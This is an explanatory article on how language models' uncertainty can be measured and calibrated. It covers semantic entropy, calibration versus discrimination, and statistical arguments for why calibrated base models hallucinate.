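# Knowledge of answers and knowledge of uncertainty in language models

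## What is the difference between knowing an answer and knowing how uncertain it is?

A large language model is a neural network that builds a reply by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also give false answers in the same fluent tone, an error researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to teach the models more facts. Other researchers study whether a model that lacks a fact still carries usable information about how uncertain its answer is.

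In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers is good reason to trust none of them, but someone who asked only once would have seen a single definite date.

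Saying that a model "knows" its answer is uncertain means only that the network's computations contain this information and that someone can extract it. It implies nothing about awareness.

### From a question to a spread of answers

The network works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates how it produces an answer with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The network takes the question as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1. "Charles" should come out as very likely. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, and "Darwin" should now be the most likely.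 It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end.

The program usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Here, *sampling* means generating a whole answer this way, which amounts to drawing one at random from all the answers the model could give. *Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times, without letting the model see its earlier replies.

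A setting named *temperature* changes the probabilities used to draw each token. The program divides every raw score by the temperature before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, four tokens have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The top token's probability rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10, all four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27. A low temperature can hide uncertainty, because close to zero the program returns the same answer every time, even if the network gave the runner-up almost as high a score. Experiments on the spread of answers therefore often use temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

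One more step gets from text to answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings with one meaning, and a count of distinct strings would mistake them for disagreement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing:

P(answer k, given the question) = the sum of P(string, given the question) over every string that means k.

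Each such group of strings is a *semantic class*, and the probabilities of all the classes together make up the model's *answer distribution* for that question. Nobody can list every string, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the distribution from fifty samples per question. The share of samples in the commonest class is the *semantic confidence*. (Semantic entropy, a related score, takes account of all the classes instead of only the largest.)

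### Four things that "confident" can mean

People say that a model "was confident" or "had no idea", and the phrase can refer to at least four different things.

A claim about what a language model knows may refer to any of four things. The first is whether the model's most likely answer is right, which takes an answer key to check. The second is the *spread*, meaning how widely the answer distribution is divided among answers that differ in meaning, which can be estimated from sampled answers alone. The third is the *stated confidence*, such as "90% sure", that a model gives when a user asks. The model generates this figure as text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to agree with the spread. The fourth is the *activations*, the intermediate numbers inside the network while it processes the question. Researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression, to read some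 quantity off the activations, which can hold information that never reaches the reply.

Evidence about one of the last three signals does not carry over to another without a separate check, although studies often treat them as interchangeable measures of one underlying state. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the three in five small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other two signals, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The spread and the probes agreed moderately in most of the tests. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports similar evidence. Linear probes on the activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a separate calibrated measure, and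 the two predictions were largely independent.

### Four cases

Spread and correctness can combine in four ways. Four hypothetical models each answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. The right answer is Canberra.

| Case | Ten samples | Semantic confidence | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 90% | Right |
| Agreed and wrong | Sydney 9, Canberra 1 | 90% | Wrong |
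| Spread, commonest answer right | Canberra 4, Sydney 3, Melbourne 2, Perth 1 | 40% | Right |
| Spread, commonest answer wrong | Sydney 4, Melbourne 3, Canberra 2, Perth 1 | 40% | Wrong |

The model that mostly answers Canberra and the model that mostly answers Sydney both split their answers nine to one, so any score computed from the counts alone must be the same for both. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* notes that an answer ChatGPT gives repeatedly isn't necessarily right. The two models with scattered answers are just as hard to tell apart, though their scatter is at least a warning. When Canberra leads with four samples out of ten, a user who asks only once is more likely than not to get a wrong city, even though the model's top answer is right.

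The right answer may also be missing from the samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct count is 1. The disagreement among the samples was useful information, but a vote among them could not have produced the correct answer.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) sorts multiple-choice questions into the same four groups to look for uncertainty and correctness inside the network. This sorting only makes sense if the two can vary separately. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that correctness is also harder for a model to judge. Whether a model would give a conflicting answer if asked again depends only on the model, but whether its answer is true also depends on the world, and the model may have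 no internal trace of its error.

### Calibration and discrimination

If the spread cannot separate right from wrong on a single question, it can only be useful over many questions. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting from the statistician A. P. Dawid. Nobody can tell from a single day whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was correct, but over a year we can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days with that forecast. A forecaster who passes this check at every percentage is *calibrated*. A model is calibrated in the same sense if, for example, the answers it holds with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

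Suppose we sample ten answers from a calibrated model for each of 100 questions. On 50 questions, nine of the ten answers agree, and on the other 50, only four do. Assume that these shares match the model's true probabilities exactly, which ten samples would not guarantee. Among the questions with 90% agreement, the most common answer should be right on 45 and wrong on 5. Among those with 40% agreement, it should be right on 20 and wrong on 30. Calibration requires the five wrong answers in the first group, because a model that got all 50 right with 90% agreement would be underconfident.

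Calibration alone, however, can be nearly useless. A model that is 50% confident in every answer, and right half the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its confidence scores lack *discrimination*, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. The model that is always 50% confident gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

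Discrimination can also exist without calibration. Suppose a model has 99% confidence in each of 50 right answers and 90% in each of 50 wrong ones. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, yet the average confidence is 94.5% and the accuracy is 50%. A user who took the confidences at face value would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy, but could still avoid every error by accepting only answers with confidence above 95%. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, inflating every confidence by the same amount does not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

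The calibrated model with 100 questions lies in between. Its 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones make 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,350 of them and ties in another 825, so the AUROC is about 0.77. That is fairly realistic, since Yona and colleagues reviewed the literature on factual questions and found that most values fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

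Ghosh and colleagues found that the two properties differed in real data. On 842 questions for which they had all the signals, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. Stated confidence had the smaller gap because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%; after calibration it never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Agreement among samples had twice the *resolution*, a measure of how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall average. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to bigger ones. But a model of any size could achieve a small gap by keeping its confidence near its overall accuracy.

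### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The hypothesis concerns models at a particular stage of training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The result is a *base model*. Nearly all chatbots are *post-trained models*, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve checkable tasks.

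It also concerns *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, more than *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains even with full knowledge because the question or the text allows several outcomes. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: doubt about which country contains Vänern is epistemic, whereas doubt about the next word after "Sweden has beautiful" is mostly aleatoric, since "lakes", "landscapes" and "cities" would all fit. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) warns that the distinction is partly a matter of convention, and that the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model one assumes. The tests of the hypothesis use questions with a single right answer, which keeps out most aleatoric uncertainty.

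Stated precisely, and following Nakkiran and colleagues, the hypothesis is this:

Training on next-token prediction alone makes a base model's answers calibrated on questions like those in its training text. This means that among questions where the model's most common answer has probability p, that answer is correct in a fraction p of cases. Sampling the model repeatedly on the same question gives an estimate of p.

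Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis requires the model to be able to predict its own answer distribution from the question alone, before it produces the first token. This condition does not involve the right answer, so the hypothesis can treat knowledge of uncertainty as separate from knowledge of the answer.

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be base models whose most common answers make up 90% of samples but are right only 60% of the time, over many ordinary questions. It would be nearly as damaging if the most common answer made up the same share of samples on every question. The model could then pass a calibration test even though that share gave no information about any particular question, so the hypothesis also requires above-chance discrimination between right and wrong answers. Finding calibration only in models that get most answers right would also count against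 the hypothesis, because knowledge of uncertainty might then be a by-product of knowing the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on four sets of questions with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error for base models that answered directly.

Other failures do not refute the hypothesis. Even a well-calibrated model will make some confident errors, so a single one is not evidence against it. Poor calibration after post-training doesn't refute it either, because training for reward no longer penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the actual text. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. The condition also tends to fail when a model writes out its reasoning on a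 hard problem before answering, since the final answer is then hard to predict from the question. These exclusions cover much of how people use language models today, so the hypothesis has considerably less practical reach.

The most suspect exclusion is the limit to "questions like those in its training text". Nakkiran and colleagues expect the hypothesis to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions, and they count such a failure as consistent with their theory. They named that exception without having tested it, but someone who labelled questions as unusual only after calibration had failed could protect the hypothesis from any result.

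## Why might training on text teach a model the spread of plausible answers?

### A birthday the model has never seen

Suppose someone asks a base model for a person's birthday that appears nowhere in its training text. If we ignore leap years and assume that births fall evenly over the year, the best possible prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. Whichever date the model then produces has a 0.27% chance of being right, so the model is calibrated even though its answers are almost always wrong.

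Training favours this prediction because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty over a body of text is the *cross-entropy loss*, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. If, for simplicity, a date is treated as one token, a model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has a penalty of ln 365, or 5.90 nats, whatever the true date is. A model that gives 90% to 1 January and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining 364 dates has a penalty of only 0.11 nats for someone born on 1 January but 8.20 for anyone else, an average of 8.18 across the 365 dates.

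If we sample one date from each model, each is right for one person in 365. A test that counted right answers would give them the same score, but their losses differ by more than 2 nats.

The same reasoning covers any set of possible answers. Suppose that, among questions the model cannot tell apart, answer k is true with frequency p(k), and the model gives it probability q(k). The average penalty is then

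−Σ p(k) ln q(k), summed over all the answers k,

and it is smallest when q(k) equals p(k) for every answer. No single passage of text displays these frequencies, since a biography gives one date and not a distribution over dates. The network can only pick them up across many people whose names carry no clue to their birthdays.

Partial knowledge of the answer also lowers the loss. If the model has learned that the person was born in autumn (September to November), it can spread its probability evenly over those 91 dates. Its loss then falls to ln 91, or 4.51 nats, and its confidence in any one of them rises to 1.1%. The model is still calibrated and its guesses are still nearly always wrong, but its spread of answers now reflects the season it has learned.

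### Why calibrated tokens are not enough

Birthdays in a fixed format are a simple case because each answer has only one wording. Most answers can be worded in many ways, and the training loss is computed on tokens and has no term for meaning, so good probabilities for the next token do not guarantee good probabilities for facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, an old design that predicts each token from only the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated token by token, but most of the text they generate is gibberish.

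Nakkiran and colleagues therefore had to explain how a penalty on tokens could produce calibration on meanings. Their theory starts with a *collapsing function*, B, which takes a question and a string and returns the string's class. Usually B groups strings by meaning, so its classes are the semantic classes of the previous section, but the mathematics works for any grouping. For birthdays, B could keep only the month. The model with a uniform spread would then give 31/365, or 8.5%, to any month of 31 days, and would be right 8.5% of the time when it picked one.

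Suppose B is a way of grouping answers into classes. A model is *B-confidence-calibrated* if the probability it assigns to its most probable class is calibrated. A model can meet this condition for one grouping and fail it for another.

### The saving from a small correction

Consider a model that fails the condition. On a large set of questions its top class has probability 0.7, but that class is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this confidence is

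−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats per question.

With a confidence of 0.6 it would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats,

a saving of 0.023. The rest of the loss comes from the choice of wording within the top class and from the choice among the other classes, and this correction leaves both alone.

*Exponential tilting* makes the correction. It adds a number t, the tilt, to the log-probability of every string in the top class, which multiplies each string's probability by e^t. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here the required tilt is about −0.44, which multiplies the top class's probability by about 0.643, reducing it from 0.7 to 0.45. The other classes keep their 0.3, and dividing both by the new total of 0.75 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

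The model can make this correction without learning new facts. Its top answer to each question stays the same, assuming no rival class overtakes it, so its accuracy does not change. The model only has to learn that, across many questions, when its answers agree this much, they are right less often than the agreement suggests.

Nakkiran and colleagues consider every rule that assigns a tilt between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, for instance "−0.44 at 70% and nothing elsewhere". A model is *locally loss-optimal* if none of these rules would lower its average loss. They prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal on those questions. This holds for every model, every grouping B and every distribution of questions.

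The proof is easiest to follow at a single level of confidence. If the confidence is c and the accuracy is a, a tilt of t changes the average loss by

ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t.

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative tilt lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small positive tilt does. When the two are equal, the slope is zero, and no tilt can lower the loss because the curve bends upwards everywhere. A rule may treat each level of confidence separately, so if no rule can lower a model's loss, the model must have c = a at every level.

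Real models are never perfectly calibrated, but the paper also proves a version of the result with error terms. For cross-entropy, it implies that the loss can be reduced by at least twice the square of the calibration error. In the example, the error is 0.1, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.02 nats, slightly below the 0.023 available. For an error of 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0002 nats. Training therefore exerts little pressure to remove small errors, so we should expect at most approximate calibration from this mechanism.

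The theorem also doesn't cover discrimination. The calibrated model described earlier was 90% confident on 50 questions and 40% confident on 50 others, and got 65 right in total. A model that was 65% confident on all 100 questions, with the same 65 right, would be just as calibrated, and no tilt based on its confidence could improve it. The model that separates the two groups still has a lower cross-entropy, because the confidence part of its loss is 0.499 nats per question instead of 0.647. But a network can only reach that lower loss by learning which questions are harder.

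### Would training find the saving?

The theorem does not show that real training reaches the point where no tilt helps. Nakkiran and colleagues instead assume, following a 2023 proposal by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues, that when a base model finishes training, no change it could easily learn would lower its loss by much. This is much weaker than assuming that the model has the lowest possible loss, and it can hold even if the model has failed to learn a great many facts.

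Mathematics only partly supports the assumption. In 2024 Błasiok and colleagues proved that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then applying those corrections to the best fit among slightly larger networks would not appreciably reduce the loss. But pretraining follows the slope of the loss in small steps, and nobody has proved that it reaches the best fit.

The reduction in loss from learning the spread of plausible answers has to appear on text outside the training set, since a network can memorise the text inside it. Developers of language models watch the loss on this held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, because the share of correct labels can still improve while the loss gets worse. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why some image classifiers are badly overconfident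 and base language models generally are not. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on differences between fields and not on an experiment that varied the stopping point.

The argument also depends on the loss being *proper*, meaning that a model minimises it by giving each outcome its true frequency. Cross-entropy is proper, so the argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example replies with the same token-by-token penalty. It doesn't apply to training that rewards a model for good answers.

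### How to change an answer one token at a time

Even a simple correction may be hard for a language model to make. The correction changes the probabilities of whole answers, but the network outputs probabilities only for the next token. To make the answer "Canberra" less likely, it must adjust the probabilities for the first token, which may come before it names any city.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia names Canberra with a total probability of 0.7. Treat each city as one token. The model begins with "Canberra" 35% of the time, with "Sydney" 15% of the time, and with "The" 50% of the time. After "The", it goes on to write "capital of Australia is" and then names Canberra in 70% of cases and Sydney in 30%. A tilt of −0.44 changes the first token like this:

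| First token | Probability before | Chance that the answer will be Canberra | Multiplier | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The middle column lists what Nakkiran and colleagues call *intermediate B-confidences*. Each is the probability, given the question and the tokens so far, that the finished answer will fall in the model's top class. If g is this probability, the multiplier is 1 + (e^t − 1)·g. The network repeats the calculation at every later token. When it reaches the city in the longer sentence, the multipliers are 0.643 for Canberra and 1 for Sydney, which changes their probabilities from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%. The total for Canberra is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

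So a network that has its intermediate B-confidences available needs very little extra computation to apply any tilt. The paper proves that a small circuit of fixed depth can calculate the new token probabilities from the old ones and the intermediate B-confidences. But the theory also needs training to find such a circuit, and the authors acknowledge that they have proved only that the corrections are easy to represent, not that they are easy to learn.

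The right answer appears nowhere in the table, and every number would be the same if the capital of Australia were Sydney. Correctness affects the numbers only through the size of the tilt, which reflects how often answers at 70% confidence are right in general. The network has to predict the answer it is about to give, and it can do that without knowing whether the answer is correct.

The hypothesis therefore requires that a base model can predict its own answer distribution from the question alone. The paper calls this claim a heuristic and specifies that the prediction must be easy for the model to learn. The claim simplifies the theory in two ways. It covers only the moment before the first token, which is probably the hardest point at which to make the prediction, and it requires the whole distribution instead of just the top probability.

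The researchers also define "easy to learn" in a way they can measure. They ask the original model each question 50 times and reduce every reply to its class. They then train a small add-on to the network, a LoRA adapter, to predict those classes directly. The remaining gap between the adapter's predictions and the model's real answer distribution measures how far the model is from being able to predict itself. This measurement doesn't require an answer key, so researchers can use it to predict whether a model will be calibrated on a set of questions before anyone marks its answers. The experiments mostly support the claim, but only the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality has a full proof.

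### What the theory leaves unprotected

The theory covers only the probability of the top class, not how the model divides the rest. If a model gives Canberra 40%, Sydney 30%, Melbourne 20% and Perth 10%, the argument supports reading the 40% as a frequency, but not the other percentages. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that reliable probabilities for every class are too much to expect when there are many classes. The corrections would have to depend on the entire distribution, and there are too many of them to learn from a limited amount of text. Scores that use all the classes, such as semantic entropy, therefore need separate evidence.

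The theory also concerns averages over a set of questions, and errors can cancel within the set. Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of 100 questions. Ten concern popular misconceptions, and the model gets two of them right. The other 90 are ordinary, and it gets 68 right. With 70 correct answers in total, the model is calibrated on the full set, though it is heavily overconfident about misconceptions. An extension of the theorem says when a model is calibrated on each group separately. This requires that no correction applied to one group alone could lower the model's loss, and the network can learn such corrections only if it can recognise which group a question belongs to.

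Trivia questions and school mathematics problems are easy to tell apart, so under the theory a model should be calibrated on both at once. This expectation doesn't extend to groups of questions chosen using an answer key. For example, no model can be calibrated on the set of questions it got wrong, where its accuracy is zero by construction. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA, whose makers deliberately chose questions that earlier models found hard, are closer to that situation than an ordinary quiz is, so calibration on them would be a stronger result than the theory guarantees.

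### Why a calibrated model makes things up

A base model that has learned the right spread for unknown birthdays will still produce a date when asked for one. Kalai and Vempala derived from this a lower limit on how often such a model states falsehoods. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor of text should assign fairly high probability to sentences of this kind, because people write them, but nearly all the ones it generates will be false.

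The argument assumes an idealised world in which training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each document contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones. The facts are also *arbitrary*, meaning that after training, every statement missing from the training text looks equally likely to be true. What someone ate for lunch is not arbitrary in this sense if they eat the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly.

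The first step is to estimate how much of the source's future text will state facts that the training text lacks. Statisticians call this share the *missing mass*, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it from the training text alone. If a given training document had arrived last, its fact would have been new exactly when no other document stated it. The share of documents whose fact occurs only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next document will state a new fact. For questions and answers, Kalai and colleagues call this share the *singleton rate*.

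A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the source, must give unseen statements as a group at least roughly as much probability as the source does. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Its error rate must therefore be at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of the birthdays that a calibrated model states should be wrong.

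This figure is a share of statements, not people. Famous people's birthdays are counted each time they appear, so the error rate could be 20% even if the model has not learned the birthdays of the great majority of people.

### The version with questions

The original proof had no place for prompts or for the reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025, by comparing the task of generating an answer with the task of judging one. Their judge faces a stream of question-and-answer pairs, half of them true and half containing a random wrong answer, and must mark each pair as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the judge if we mark an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The theorem then states:

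error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The fraction uses the numbers of valid and wrong answers per question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces answers above the threshold and how often the training source does.

For the unseen birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with a uniform spread gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so when used as a judge it rejects every date. It is then right about all the false pairs and wrong about all the true ones, an error rate of one half. Neither the model nor the source ever produces a date to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. If "I don't know" isn't among the valid replies, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for the model's own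 answers. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

For arbitrary facts in general, the result takes this form, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The correction terms are not always negligible. For a calibrated model of birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples, but about 19% with a billion. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most the singleton rate plus a term that shrinks as N grows, so this minimum can't be raised much.

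*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, uses nearly the same reasoning as Nakkiran and colleagues to explain why δ should be small in a base model. Suppose we multiply the probability of every answer above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s has magnitude δ, so if δ is not zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss. A small δ is a weaker requirement than B-confidence-calibration because it involves a single threshold. Even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would meet this requirement.

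A model can avoid the limit by answering "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday was missing from its training text. It then makes no errors, but if the source always states a date, and 20% of the source's statements are about such people, δ rises to 0.2 and cancels the singleton rate. Under this theory, the model counts as miscalibrated because it no longer imitates its source, although a user would find it more trustworthy. Kalai and colleagues therefore call errors inevitable only for base models. They argue separately that errors survive later training because most tests reward guessing.

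Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. The theorem counts such replies as valid, but a model that fits its training text will use them only as often as the text does for that kind of question, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

### How far the limit applies

The limit applies only to facts without a pattern. A network can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 from other examples, so errors on such comparisons are not statistically inevitable. Country capitals appear so often in text that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

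References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors and publishers repeat them in many places, which should keep the singleton rate low, yet invented references have been among the best-known errors of language models. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles along with everything else. If so, the singleton rate is only a minimum for the error rate, and other causes can push the actual rate far higher.

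More training text does not necessarily lower the floor. In many collections, a few items are very common and many are rare, and the share that occurs exactly once can stay roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which may leave some repeated facts appearing only once.

Evidence on the predicted relation comes mostly from small, controlled settings, because outsiders can rarely see the training text of commercial models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training set in simulations, and that errors rose and fell as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

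Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration isn't what causes hallucination and that a less calibrated model wouldn't be more truthful, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* might suggest otherwise. Under the assumptions about sparse and patternless facts, they drop the requirement of calibration and consider only how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. Any model that gives these statements some probability will almost certainly state falsehoods, and on average nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. If the model spreads its guesses, most are false because there are so many false statements, and if it concentrates on one guess, it has no basis for choosing the right one. The proof counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, and it gives the model no feedback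 on its errors, so it doesn't rule out improvement through later training.

A model that answers "1 January" for every unseen birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, exactly as often as a model that spreads its answers evenly over the year. But if a user asks each model for the same stranger's birthday fifty times, the first gives the same date every time and the second gives about 47 different dates.

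## How is the spread measured from repeated queries?

Fifty repetitions of the question are enough to tell the two birthday models apart, because a date in a fixed format is easy to compare with another date. For ordinary answers the measurement takes four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, including any instruction about length or format, and the temperature.
2. Send the prompt several times, each time in a fresh conversation.
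3. Sort the answers into semantic classes.
4. Compute a score from the number of answers in each class.

Asking for ten answers in a single reply would not work, because the model would see its earlier answers and probably avoid repeating them.

Semantic confidence uses only the largest class. *Semantic entropy* uses them all:

−Σ p(k) ln p(k), summed over the classes k,

where p(k) is the share of samples in class k. It is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if n samples all differ in meaning.

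Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia's capital fall into three classes: Canberra 6, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1. Semantic confidence is 0.6, and semantic entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898 nats.

Swapping the counts for Canberra and Sydney would make the most common answer wrong but change neither the entropy nor the semantic confidence. An entropy of 0.898 is equivalent to an even choice among about 2.5 cities, since e^0.898 ≈ 2.5. The entropy would be 0.673 if the answers split 6–4 between two cities, and 1.228 if six answers named one city and the other four each named a different one. Semantic confidence would still be 0.6 in both cases.

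Entropy computed on the raw strings mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation in wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the strings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers into one class lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

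In the 6–3–1 example, suppose the six Canberra answers come in three wordings (3, 2 and 1) and the three Sydney answers in two (2 and 1). The string entropy is then 1.70 nats, 0.80 of which comes from differences in wording. In the worst case, a model answers Canberra ten times in ten different wordings. Its string entropy is 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples, but its semantic entropy is zero.

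### Deciding which answers mean the same

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same class if each entails the other. With a one-way test, the vague answer "a city in Australia" could put "Canberra" and "Sydney" in the same class, because both entail it. Kuhn and colleagues also attach the question to each answer, since "Paris" by itself is not a statement.

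To apply the test, they used DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters already trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked its groupings by hand on 300 answers and found them correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, which contains questions about a supplied passage.

The most common difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the answers into classes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The reference answer was 1998. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate classes and flagged the model as uncertain.

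A mismatch like this can also distort a calibration test. If six of ten samples give the full date and four give only the year, semantic confidence is 60%, but a grader with "1998" as the reference answer would accept all ten. Over many such questions, the model would look underconfident. The theory of calibration assumes that the grouping used to compute confidence also determines which answers count as right.

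Merging answers that differ in meaning hides real disagreement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave a protein variant ending in "C", which is right, and sometimes one ending in "D", which is wrong. A tool that overlooked the last letter would count these answers as the same.

The algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class, which can cause further errors. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Although that is true of meanings, a classifier's outputs don't always follow the same rule, so the classes can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

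The alternative to a specialised classifier is a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. They chose it for their main experiments because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to group the answers of five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 itself. Even a stronger judge isn't neutral, because one that can't distinguish two technical terms could merge them in exactly the cases where the tested model confuses them.

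### How well the score finds errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from Meta with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and sampled ten answers per question. The largest model answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.89 different answers to questions it got right and 3.89 to those it got wrong. Simply counting the different answers gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

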